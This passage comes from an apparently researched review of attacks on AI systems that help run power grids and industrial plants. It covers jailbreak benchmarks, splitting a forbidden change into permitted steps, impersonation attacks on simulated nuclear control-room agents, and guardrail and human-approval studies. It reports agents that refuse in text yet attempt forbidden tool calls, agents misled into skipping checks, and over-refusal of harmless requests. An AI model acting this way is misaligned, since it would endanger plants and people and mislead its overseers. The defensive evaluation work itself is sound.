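Adding detectors can also increase false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 1 per cent of normal readings and any one can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is nearly 3 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but an attacker would then need to fool only one. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, note that running several industrial detectors in parallel also makes them harder to operate.

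Sánchez Collado tested a moving-target defence, which changes features of the system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In his tests, it made intrusion detection more robust, partly because the detector relied less on a few features, and it added little computation.

### What a certificate proves

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove that no permitted input can produce a forbidden output. For example, if an attacker can change each of the linear detector's readings by at most 0.01, its score during the fault cannot fall below 0.4 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The alarm will therefore sound for every combination of such changes, including those that nobody has tested.

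A neural network takes more work to verify because its units respond non-linearly. Verification software sets simple upper and lower limits on each unit's response and carries these limits through to the output. The final limits always contain the true output but may be far too wide. For example, if two internal values lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, their difference is always zero, but software that bounds them separately can establish only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The usual remedy is to divide the input range into smaller parts and calculate tighter limits for each, which can take a very long time.

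The search can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time allowed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition gave tools 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won, but the organisers still describe neural-network verification as an open problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use the tool to check the stability and safety of controllers. Many earlier methods for doing this scaled poorly or required a particular type of system.

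A certificate covers only the property and input range that the engineer specifies. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses certificates that prove a chosen quantity stays above zero for every input between stated lower and upper limits. The proof does not cover attacks that push a reading outside those limits. If the property concerns how the plant will behave, a controller's certificate also depends on the model of the plant.

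The most detailed test on power grids is by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. Neural networks can approximate these settings much faster than conventional software, but their answers may break a limit. Giraud and colleagues trained networks to predict every voltage on grids of 57 to 793 nodes, then compared the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases with the largest violation that verification could not rule out. The last two columns are for networks whose training also penalised this proven worst case. All figures are percentages of nominal voltage.

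| Grid | Ordinary training, worst in tests | Ordinary training, proven limit | Verified training, worst in tests | Verified training, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0 | 344 | 0 | 13 |
| 118 nodes | 3 | 132 | 2 | 38 |
| 300 nodes | 13 | 273 | 8 | 37 |
| 793 nodes | 1 | 5,300 | 5 | 35 |

The limit of 5,300 per cent is the tightest that the software could prove within 300 seconds, and the network may never predict such a voltage. The new training method reduced the limit to 35 per cent, which is still several times the usual tolerance. Giraud and colleagues accept that it may need to fall further before widespread use. They did prove that one network could not overload any line on the 57-node grid.

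Their certificates apply to a grid with a fixed layout and demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal at each node, so they don't cover higher demand or a line that is out of service. The same method could not verify line flows for a different type of neural network, which predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to conventional software. Narrowing the range of demand brought nearly all of that network's proven violations close to zero, so an operator can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by using the network in fewer conditions.

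The extra training gave a better safety limit on voltage but made some other predictions less accurate. It also increased training time by up to 42 per cent, from 20 to 28 hours on the largest grid. The cost-accuracy score fell from 97.8 to 95.8 per cent on the 300-node grid, although it rose on the largest grid. There, the average match between predicted and actual demand at each node fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent.

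Proving that no harmful change exists can be difficult even without a neural network. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) looked for the smallest change in demand that would leave a 14-node grid with no workable generator settings. A standard solver found the right answer, a change of 0.178, but after an hour it still could not rule out that a change of almost zero would be enough. Their method narrows this gap by also searching for responses that keep the grid within its limits.

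### Attack or ordinary change?

A model can also fail without an attacker when conditions drift from those in its training data. For example, a stability model trained on one pattern of generation may do worse when more power comes from wind. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) adapts such a model to new conditions instead of retraining it from scratch. On three test grids, this improved accuracy by 0.5 to 5 per cent over conventional methods.

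Retraining on new data can help a model adapt to a real change in conditions, but during an attack it may teach the model to accept false readings. Shi and colleagues give the example of a heatwave, when demand really is unusually high and the forecast should reflect it. A detector that rejects unfamiliar readings could discard the data that matter most, and a repair based on past behaviour could make the heatwave look like a normal day. An operator needs outside evidence, such as weather data or an independent meter, before deciding whether to retrain the model or distrust its inputs.

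Sampling future conditions is a fair way to test for ordinary changes, but testing for attacks requires a search for the worst change. This search can also be useful without an attacker because, as Chevalier and Wheeler point out, fluctuations in renewable power can challenge a grid much as an attack can.

### How realistic are the attackers?

Chung and Zhang assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, which few attackers would have. Their method is a useful, demanding test of the defence, but the number of violations does not predict what a typical intruder would achieve. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises many studies of network intrusion detectors for ignoring relationships between features in real traffic, and lists query limits among the factors a realistic test should include. Sánchez Collado recommends attacking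 real traffic and equipment instead of only changing numbers in a dataset.

Keeping a model secret offers only limited protection. Attacks developed on a substitute model can also work on the secret one, and *HKD-ACPA* needs only past outputs and local data. Sánchez Collado also shows that tools for explaining a model's decisions to operators or auditors can help an attacker find the model's weak points. An operator should therefore restrict access to these explanations as well as to the model.

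Attackers have already shown an interest in these systems. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of demand forecasts. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid, but those intruders switched off power through the control systems and did not need to fool a learned model.

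Adversarial examples are more useful to an attacker who can alter data, for instance through customers' meters or an outside weather service, but cannot command equipment. An attacker who can already open circuit breakers has little reason to make subtle changes to a forecast, but could use adversarial examples to hide the effects of controlling equipment from a detector. An operator can therefore start by listing who can change each of a model's inputs, then test the model against simultaneous changes to those inputs.

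## Does rewording a request defeat a language model's refusals?

Like a system that reads sensor values, an LLM can respond differently after a change that looks unimportant to a person. Published tests show that rewording a request gets past the refusals of many models, including some from 2026. Most of these tests cover general subjects such as crime and weapons. The two that deal most directly with control systems are preprints that scored only the models' replies, so they do not show what would have happened to a plant or a grid.

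### Why wording matters to the model but not to the valve

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline. The model becomes more likely to refuse requests that resemble those examples, but the training does not give it a definition of a dangerous action, so it may answer a dangerous request that is worded in an unfamiliar way. Researchers call a prompt written to get past refusals a jailbreak.

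Suppose an assistant can operate the inlet valve of a petrol tank. One operator types "open the inlet to 80 per cent" and another types "inlet to 80, please". If the software turns both into the same command, petrol enters at the same rate, and a gate that checks the command receives the same input each time, so the wording cannot affect its decision. The wording can still affect a filter that checks the operators' text. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating LLM advice in industry, also checks the proposed action, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a recommendation that is unauthorised or physically unworkable.

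### Dividing a change into permitted steps

Rewording disguises a request without changing the requested action. An attacker can also divide a forbidden change into steps. A gate that ignores wording does not solve this problem, because the rules allow each step.

If the agent may open the inlet valve by up to 5 percentage points at a time without approval, eight steps can take the valve from 40 to 80 per cent open. A cumulative limit of 10 points in any hour would stop the third step. The limit has to count every change to the valve, whichever conversation or agent it came from, or the attacker can reset the count by starting a new conversation. It also has to cover other equipment with the same effect, such as the outlet valve.

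The gate should also check the state that each step would produce, including how much margin is left. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, supply a city that uses 120 MW, so each carries 40 MW. If an agent opens one line, the other two carry 60 MW each and nothing is overloaded. But if either of them then trips, the last line would carry 120 MW, which is more than its rating. A gate that checks only for overloads would let the agent open the first line and reject opening a second, while a gate that applies the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, would reject opening the first.

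Each method covers a weakness in the other. The state check depends on a correct model and accurate measurements, while the cumulative limit needs only a record of past commands. But the cumulative limit ignores the tank's condition, so it will sometimes block a large change that is harmless because the tank is nearly empty.

Attacks of this kind have worked on LLM agents outside industry. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls produced a harmful result in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Many guardrails that screen an LLM's input or output check one message at a time. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these guardrails, distinguishes them from session-level guardrails, which check the whole conversation and so help against a divided request. However, the conversation does not record what another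 operator has just done to the same valve.

### A benchmark based on grid reliability rules

In *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations* (April 2026), Hammadia, Rea and colleagues tested three models on scenarios from nine NERC reliability standards, which cover emergency operations, transmission operations and the protection of critical infrastructure. The attacker is an authorised user, such as an operator, who writes prompts to get advice that breaks the standards.

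The attacks succeeded 33.1 per cent of the time overall, and 63.17 per cent of the time with the strongest of three methods. They succeeded 55.04 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 44.34 per cent against GPT-4o mini, and never against Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The overall rate is the plain average of the three models' rates and describes none of them well. The strongest method never worked against Claude, so if Hammadia and colleagues tried it equally often on each model, it must have worked in about 95 per cent of attempts on the other two. In a second experiment, they refined the wording of the two simpler methods and reached 30.6 per cent, which is slightly below the first overall rate but excludes the strongest method. They conclude that small adjustments can make simple methods more effective.

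These three models are small, inexpensive versions from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The benchmark counted a success when a model produced text that violated a reliability standard, and it did not simulate the effect on a grid. A violation can mean neglecting a required procedure or overloading a line, and a single success rate does not separate the two.

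The threat model also limits what the result means for safety. An operator who wants to open a breaker improperly can usually do so without asking an assistant. Bad advice adds more risk when the user does not know how to cause the harm without help, or when an agent or a colleague will act on the assistant's text.

### Results for newer models

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers sent each model 264 requests directly and again in forms altered by known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for the direct requests to 18.65 per cent for the altered ones.

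The effect of rewording varied greatly between models. In the three smaller models, the share of unsafe responses rose by about 21 percentage points on average. Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered requests than to the direct ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that these three may be robust, may not have understood the altered requests, or may have refused because the text looked like a jailbreak. The automated judge may also have made errors. A model that refuses anything with an unusual format could also refuse a legitimate work order copied from an old maintenance system.

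A high refusal rate for direct requests did not predict a high refusal rate for altered versions of them. Direct requests about violent crime produced unsafe responses only 1.56 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any category, but the altered versions produced them about 17 per cent of the time. A company that tests an assistant only with plainly worded dangerous requests may therefore greatly overestimate the assistant's robustness.

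None of the benchmark's eleven categories concerns control systems. The benchmark also tested only single messages to models without tools, whereas *NRT-Bench* (2026) lets an attacker pressure simulated control-room agents over many messages.

Commercial developers often add classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers for forbidden content. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such safeguards with expert attackers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for every system it tested, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. But jailbreaking is getting harder in some areas. The expert time needed to get help with biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

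How much safeguards have improved depends heavily on the subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that an AISI attacker took about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most effort into the subjects they consider most dangerous. A request to raise a pump's speed mentions nothing suspicious, so a classifier trained to recognise biological weapons is unlikely to stop it.

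An agent may also refuse a request in its text and still attempt the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recorded their tool calls separately from their text. When the developer's instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs where its final text refused, compared with 7 per cent for Claude.

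The share of runs without a forbidden call also varied with the developer's instructions, by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools, rather than from better judgement about which calls to make. The users' wording had less effect in this study, where naming the tool instead of describing the goal made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. The "infrastructure" scenarios concerned passwords and software settings, so they provide no direct evidence about physical equipment.

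### Commands to industrial machines

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) wrote 209 commands for four industrial systems: a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. They then ran two publicly available classifiers on the text of each command, without supplying the permitted ranges or the state of the machine.

| Type of command | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian 3 |
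|---|---|---|
| Asks to bypass a protection | Missed 34 of 87 | Missed 2 of 87 |
| Requests a value outside the permitted range | Missed 31 of 35 | Missed 8 of 35 |
| Would violate an interlock in the current state | Missed 28 of 28 | Missed 16 of 28 |
| Harmless in normal conditions | Flagged 2 of 49 | Flagged 26 of 49 |

Llama Guard let most of the dangerous values through, while Granite Guardian flagged more than half of the harmless commands. Neither could have detected an interlock violation except by chance, because the text does not contain the necessary information. The same command to set a machine to 100 revolutions a minute may be safe when its light curtain is clear and dangerous when someone has broken the beam.

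Taukoor and colleagues gave four small language models 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one state and unsafe in the other. A model that receives only the command cannot reliably get both right. One model allowed everything and another refused everything. The model that refused everything was more accurate overall, at 66 per cent compared with 34, only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

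After the researchers added the equipment's rules and its current state, the models got both answers right in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, which confirms that the information was sufficient. The program is not an independent test, though, because the same rules defined the correct answers.

The researchers also tested a model that turns requests into machine commands. When they told it to refuse unsafe requests, it stopped producing commands for 23 of the 30 out-of-range requests it had previously acted on. But it still acted on all ten requests that claimed someone had approved the action. No wording can prove that such a claim is true, so the system has to look up the approval in a record that the requester cannot edit.

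### What happens after fifty attempts?

A model that usually refuses a request can still fail if an attacker keeps rewording it. If the model refuses each wording 99 per cent of the time and the results are independent, the chance that it refuses 50 wordings in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. The attacker therefore has a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one success. With 300 wordings, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

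Real attempts are not independent, partly because the model may always refuse some requests and sometimes answer others. Suppose the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other 99. The average refusal rate is 99 per cent, but repeating a randomly chosen request 50 times would give only a 1 per cent chance of getting an answer.

Larsen's (2025) results in *The Instability of Safety* fall between these two extremes. He sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small models 20 times, changing only the random numbers and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests produced different decisions on different tries. The rest received the same decision every time, usually a refusal. Some of the differences came from the automated judge, and a change from refusing to giving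 partial information counted as a different decision.

*Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused a request for instructions to cause a blackout on every repeat. Resending identical text may therefore help an attacker very little.

A skilled attacker uses each response to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attack continues. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it or share it. The attacker may also practise on a separate copy of the model, in which case the operator's logs will show only the final attempt. The 39.5 per cent figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real risk.

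An operator can limit the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and have the same refusal rate, suspending the user after five would reduce the chance of success from 39.5 to 4.9 per cent. But someone whose legitimate instruction is refused will also rephrase it. Suspension could lock them out during an emergency, so the operator needs another way to give the command.

### Refusing a legitimate instruction

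Emergency instructions can sound like sabotage. In the 2003 blackout, disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron might have relieved the overloaded lines. An assistant that has learned to refuse requests to cut off a city's power might refuse to help an operator do this, and the overload could spread while the operator rephrased the request.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using about 10,000 prompts made by rewriting 2,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2 per cent for Llama 2 13B. Most of the models were small or several years old, and none of the requests came from a control room.

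The study also looked for refused prompts with close equivalents that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7 per cent of the prompts, but the study rated 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals as severe contradictions, compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's. This rating depends partly on how each model represents words internally, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, two models with the same refusal rate can behave very differently when an operator rephrases a question.

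Inconsistent answers can cause trouble even when nobody is attacking. Suppose two operators want to take transformer T2 out of service. One asks the assistant "Can we switch out T2?" and is told to go ahead, while the other asks "Is it safe to isolate T2?" and is told to wait. If conditions have not changed, at least one answer is wrong, and neither operator can tell which from the assistant's confident prose.

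### How to test equivalent wordings

A test should start from the requested action and the state of the plant, because these determine the correct response. Engineers first decide whether the assistant should accept, refuse or ask for more information. They then write several versions of the request, with the abbreviations, local equipment names and hurried phrasing that operators use.

People who know the plant have to confirm that the reworded versions of a request mean the same thing. Anonto and colleagues used software that scores how similar two sentences are, which is practical for thousands of general prompts. This is risky for control commands because "open the breaker" and "close the breaker" differ by only one word, so the software could score them as similar even though they mean opposite things. If the assistant produces a machine command, engineers can also check that every version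 leads to the same command.

The test set should include reworded versions of requests the assistant must accept as well as ones it must refuse. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The set should also include pairs like those of Taukoor and colleagues, in which the wording stays the same but the state changes. The assistant should give the same answer to every wording of a request when the state is the same, and change its answer when the state makes the action unsafe.

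An average score can hide how often an assistant's answers change with the wording. Suppose engineers test 100 actions in five wordings each, and the assistant gets 475 of the 500 answers right, or 95 per cent. The 25 errors could fall on 25 different actions, making the assistant inconsistent on a quarter of the actions, or on only five, in which case it is consistent on all 100 but always wrong on those five. Engineers should therefore report how many actions the assistant got right in every wording, and list the errors by how much harm they could cause.

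The five wordings of one action are not independent trials, so if all 500 answers are correct, the 3/n rule should use n = 100, the number of actions. This gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the share of actions with an error. The bound holds only if the actions and wordings represent normal use.

Testers also need to try each wording several times at the settings the company will use. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model can pass a test with one prompt per request and still change its decision after a slight rephrasing. Larsen found that even with identical wording, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched its most common decision across all settings only 92.5 per cent of the time.

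For dangerous requests, engineers should count any unsafe answer as a failure rather than judge a model by its most common decision. A model that refuses 12 times out of 20 mostly refuses, but an attacker needs only one answer. Even 20 refusals in a row are consistent with a true answer rate of up to about 14 per cent, so engineers should also have skilled testers search for wordings that produce an unsafe answer. Engineers should repeat both kinds of test after any change to the model or its instructions, because Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that a few added sentences can greatly change what a model does.

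## Do guardrails, advisers and human approval make AI operators safer?

A company that uses LLM agents to run equipment can add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. It can use guardrails to check what the agents read, plan or do, add another agent as a safety adviser, or require a person to approve important actions. Each has prevented harm in some tests, but the benefit depends heavily on the model, the attack and the information available to the checker. The evidence on guardrails and advisers comes from simulations in 2026 preprints, and most experiments on human approval took place outside control rooms.

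### A nuclear control room run by language models

*NRT-Bench*, a preprint from June 2026, tests a team of five LLM agents that run a simulated nuclear power plant. A senior operator is in command, two operators control the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator does minor tasks, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each run, the same model plays all five roles.

The attacker, another LLM, cannot command the plant directly but can send messages through four channels. It can pose as an outsider such as a regulator, as a manager or maintenance worker, or as a supplier with a revised procedure. It can also send messages through a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators consult. It has up to ten turns and receives a short summary of the effect after each one, so it can change its approach.

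The benchmark measures harm by the state of the simulated plant. The plant has six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and each can be intact, degraded or lost. An attack counts as successful only if the plant loses at least one of them. This is stricter than counting unsafe text, but the plant is a simplified simulation with 14 process variables. The results show how often messages mislead the agents. They cannot be used to predict how often a real reactor, with its physics and automatic protection, would reach a dangerous state.

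The researchers recorded 149 attack sessions and replayed the same messages against four fairly small models.

| Model | Sessions that lost a safety function | Attack success rate | Most successful type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | Posing as an authority (22.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | Posing as an authority (16.1%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | Creating urgency (16.7%) |
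| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | Creating urgency (16.7%) |

The totals are too close to rank the models. The models seem to differ more by type of attack, although each type accounts for only 29 to 48 sessions. Qwen resisted false authority best, losing a safety function in 6.5 per cent of those sessions, and GPT resisted gradual escalation best, losing one in 4.9 per cent.

### Why the same guardrails gave different results

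The researchers also attacked GPT and Claude with new messages in eight set-ups, with about 72 sessions for each model in each set-up. The set-ups differed in whether ten guardrails were all on or all off, whether the safety adviser was present, and whether the plant started in normal operation or with a small leak of reactor coolant. The guardrails included checking the sender's signature, requiring a second agent to agree to high-impact actions, and requiring the agents to cite a procedure. The table shows the attack success rates.

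| Start | Adviser | GPT, no guardrails | GPT, ten guardrails | Claude, no guardrails | Claude, ten guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In normal operation, the guardrails and adviser together reduced GPT's losses of a safety function to one session in 72. With the same protection, Claude lost a safety function in 31 of 72 sessions. Averaged over the four rows, the guardrails lowered GPT's loss rate from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent and raised Claude's from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent.

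*NRT-Bench* concludes that the same defence can help one model and hurt another. The evidence that the guardrails hurt Claude is weak, because even the largest increase, from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent, is a difference of seven sessions and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that they gave Claude no measurable benefit. The researchers also caution that they ran each model with only one random seed and that the largest effects need repeating.

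The adviser's effect was uneven too. It lowered both models' average rates by about 3 percentage points, but when the plant had a leak and no guardrails, GPT did much worse with the adviser than without it. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT adviser rejected. Because the adviser and the operators ran on the same model, a message that misled the operators could mislead the adviser for the same reason. A company could use a different model for the adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

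The researchers suggest that the guardrails worked less well for Claude because its agents wrote more of their harmful messages as ordinary prose. The guardrails looked for structured items such as action requests and procedure citations. If this explanation is correct, some decisions affected the plant without passing through the checks. A real control system could prevent this by carrying out only commands in a fixed format that have passed every check.

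### What replayed attacks and a mock approver leave untested

Both models lost a safety function more than twice as often under the new attacks as in the replay. GPT lost one in 23.7 per cent of the new sessions and 11.4 per cent of the replayed ones. For Claude the figures were 37.5 and 8.7 per cent, so it was safer than GPT in the replay but more vulnerable to the new attacks.

A recorded attack does not adapt to the model's replies. If an agent asks a supposed manager for identification, a live attacker can invent an excuse, but a replay sends the next recorded message regardless. Replay makes comparisons between models fairer because each receives identical messages, but it gives a poor estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

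The lower rates may also have other causes. The researchers filtered the sessions before the replay, and none of the remaining sessions came from the set-up in which GPT had done best.

Human approval is largely untested, because high-impact actions need permission from a mock console, a program that follows fixed rules. In the new sessions, attacks that tried to exploit this console succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time against GPT and 49.2 per cent against Claude. A real supervisor might phone the manager who supposedly sent the request, or notice that it makes no sense, but might also be tired or believe the same forged message as the agents. So the experiment cannot show whether a person would do better or worse than the console.

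### Would a mixed group of models be safer?

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. The published counts imply that 37 sessions defeated one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. *NRT-Bench* describes the failures as almost disjoint and suggests that a panel that acts only when all four models agree would have blocked all 50 attacks.

This pattern is close to what would be expected if the four models failed independently. At their measured failure rates, about 55 sessions would then defeat at least one model, and about 9 would defeat two or more, compared with the 13 observed. There would be only a 2 per cent chance that any session defeated all four. The models' failures perhaps overlap slightly more than chance would predict, and there is no sign that they overlap less.

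Each model also faced each session only once. GPT might have failed in different sessions on a second run, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between two models is due to chance.

The panel is hypothetical, because the four models never voted on the same action. Each ran its own plant, and the plants developed differently. If GPT's team lost cooling after opening a valve, Claude's team may never have considered opening that valve, so its success does not show that it would have voted against opening it.

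Voting would help only if each model judged the same proposed action before seeing the other votes, and if the models' mistakes had different causes. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Models that share false data would also fail together. An attacker who knows about the panel can look for a message that persuades every model.

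Voting also adds false rejections. If each of four models independently rejects 5 per cent of safe actions, a panel that requires unanimity will reject 18.5 per cent. In an accident, a rejected action may be the one that restores cooling. Requiring only three votes out of four would cut false rejections to 1.4 per cent, but an attack that misled three models would then succeed. Attacks misled three models in two of the 149 sessions.

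### Agents that can check independent meters

In November 2026 Xia tested whether LLM agents would look for other evidence without being told to. He asked Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to decide the same solar export requests he had used to test his independent-evidence gate. The agents could use the state estimate and the network twin, but could also read up to 12 smart meters and try out up to half of a requested change. They could then approve all or part of the change, reject it or refer it to a person.

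When an attacker falsified the solar data, none of the agents' decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage over the limit, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. Xia had expected the agents to fail as often as the ordinary gate. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. The agents read the independent meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, although nothing required them to, and often noticed that the readings were higher than the estimate.

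This caution was easy to undermine. In a note added to the data, Xia posed as the company that manages the solar panels and claimed that verification was unnecessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Wrong phase labels in the operator's records, which no attacker had altered, led to another five violations in 69 unsafe requests.

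The independent-evidence gate would have prevented seven of these eight violations. Written rules were less reliable. When Xia put a checking procedure in the agents' instructions, none of the agents followed the note, but wrong phase labels still caused seven violations. A script that followed the written procedure exactly also made mistakes, because rules short enough to fit in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

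The agents were also cautious when the data were correct and the request was safe, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the solar power requested. The trusting script released 96 per cent with the gate in place. For a narrow decision like this one, a good gate may therefore help an operator more than a more careful agent would.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When it was optional, Haiku called it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. He then made the gate mandatory by blocking any approval it had not verified.

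| Model | Violations with optional checking | Violations with mandatory checking |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

The small increases could be due to chance. Mandatory checking did not reduce violations because nearly all of them came from actions that the gate had wrongly verified, mostly when phase labels were wrong. With wrong labels, 44 of the 135 changes that the gate verified after a quarter-size test action were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size test action. For these agents, improving the gate would have prevented more violations than requiring its use.

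Enforcement matters more when an agent does not check on its own. When checking was optional, a script that never used the gate caused 72 violations in the same 164 unsafe cases. The mandatory rule blocked all of these violations, but also every safe request, because the script never requested verification. A mandatory gate is still useful with a careful agent, even if it rarely changes the result, because an operator cannot assume the agent will stay careful after a model update or a misleading note.

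Xia tested only one family of models, on one network, with tools that labelled the source of each reading. Agents without these labels might be less likely to notice which evidence is independent. The attackers in these tests also did not adapt their false data to the agents' checks.

### Protection, false alarms and delay

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a physical body, such as a robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on a simulated household robot. The robot received 300 dangerous instructions, disguised by five attack methods, and 300 safe ones. The table shows the results when DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions. Llama Guard and EMBGuard come in several versions, so their times are given as ranges across those versions.

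| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Time taken, compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 42% | None | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 18% | 3% | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 17% | 18% | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| MADRA | The instruction, through a debate between LLM agents | 25% | 6% | 4.7 |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 24% | 3% | 15 |
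| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 32% | 4% | Slightly over 1 |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using rules written by an LLM | 15% | 75% | 20 |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it hardly distinguished dangerous instructions from safe ones. It intervened in 77 per cent of the attacks and 75 per cent of the safe tasks. When GPT-4o planned the actions, these figures were 93 and 91 per cent. Much of RoboSafe's protection therefore came from stopping the robot most of the time. Llama Guard allowed only slightly more harm and blocked very few safe instructions.

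MADRA's protection again depended on which model was the planner. With GPT-4o, 13 per cent of attacks ended in harm, compared with 25 per cent with DeepSeek. Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image as well as the text made both miss more attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary household scene made a dangerous instruction look harmless.

With GPT-4o, RoboSafe's checks took 22.8 seconds per task, almost as long as Spain's grid took to separate from its neighbours in the 2025 blackout. Llama Guard took less than a second, and AgentSpec's fixed rules took practically no time.

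A guardrail that checks each action just before it runs has the most recent information, but it may stop a sequence halfway. Suppose an agent plans to open a petrol tank's inlet and then its outlet, so that the level stays steady. If the guardrail blocks only the second step, the tank will keep filling. A guardrail for industrial equipment therefore has to check the whole sequence before it starts, or be able to reverse the steps already taken.

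These were household tasks, and the attacks aimed to mislead the robot's planner rather than the guardrails. The percentages do not carry over to a process plant, and an attacker who adapted to the guardrails would probably succeed more often.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

The most direct figures on human approval come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company, which develops Claude, hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

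The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. They rejected about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If human and automated mistakes had been independent, they would have caught about 16. A safeguard that stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions reduces their number by a factor of 1.16, while the lowest safety integrity level for a trip requires a factor of at least ten.

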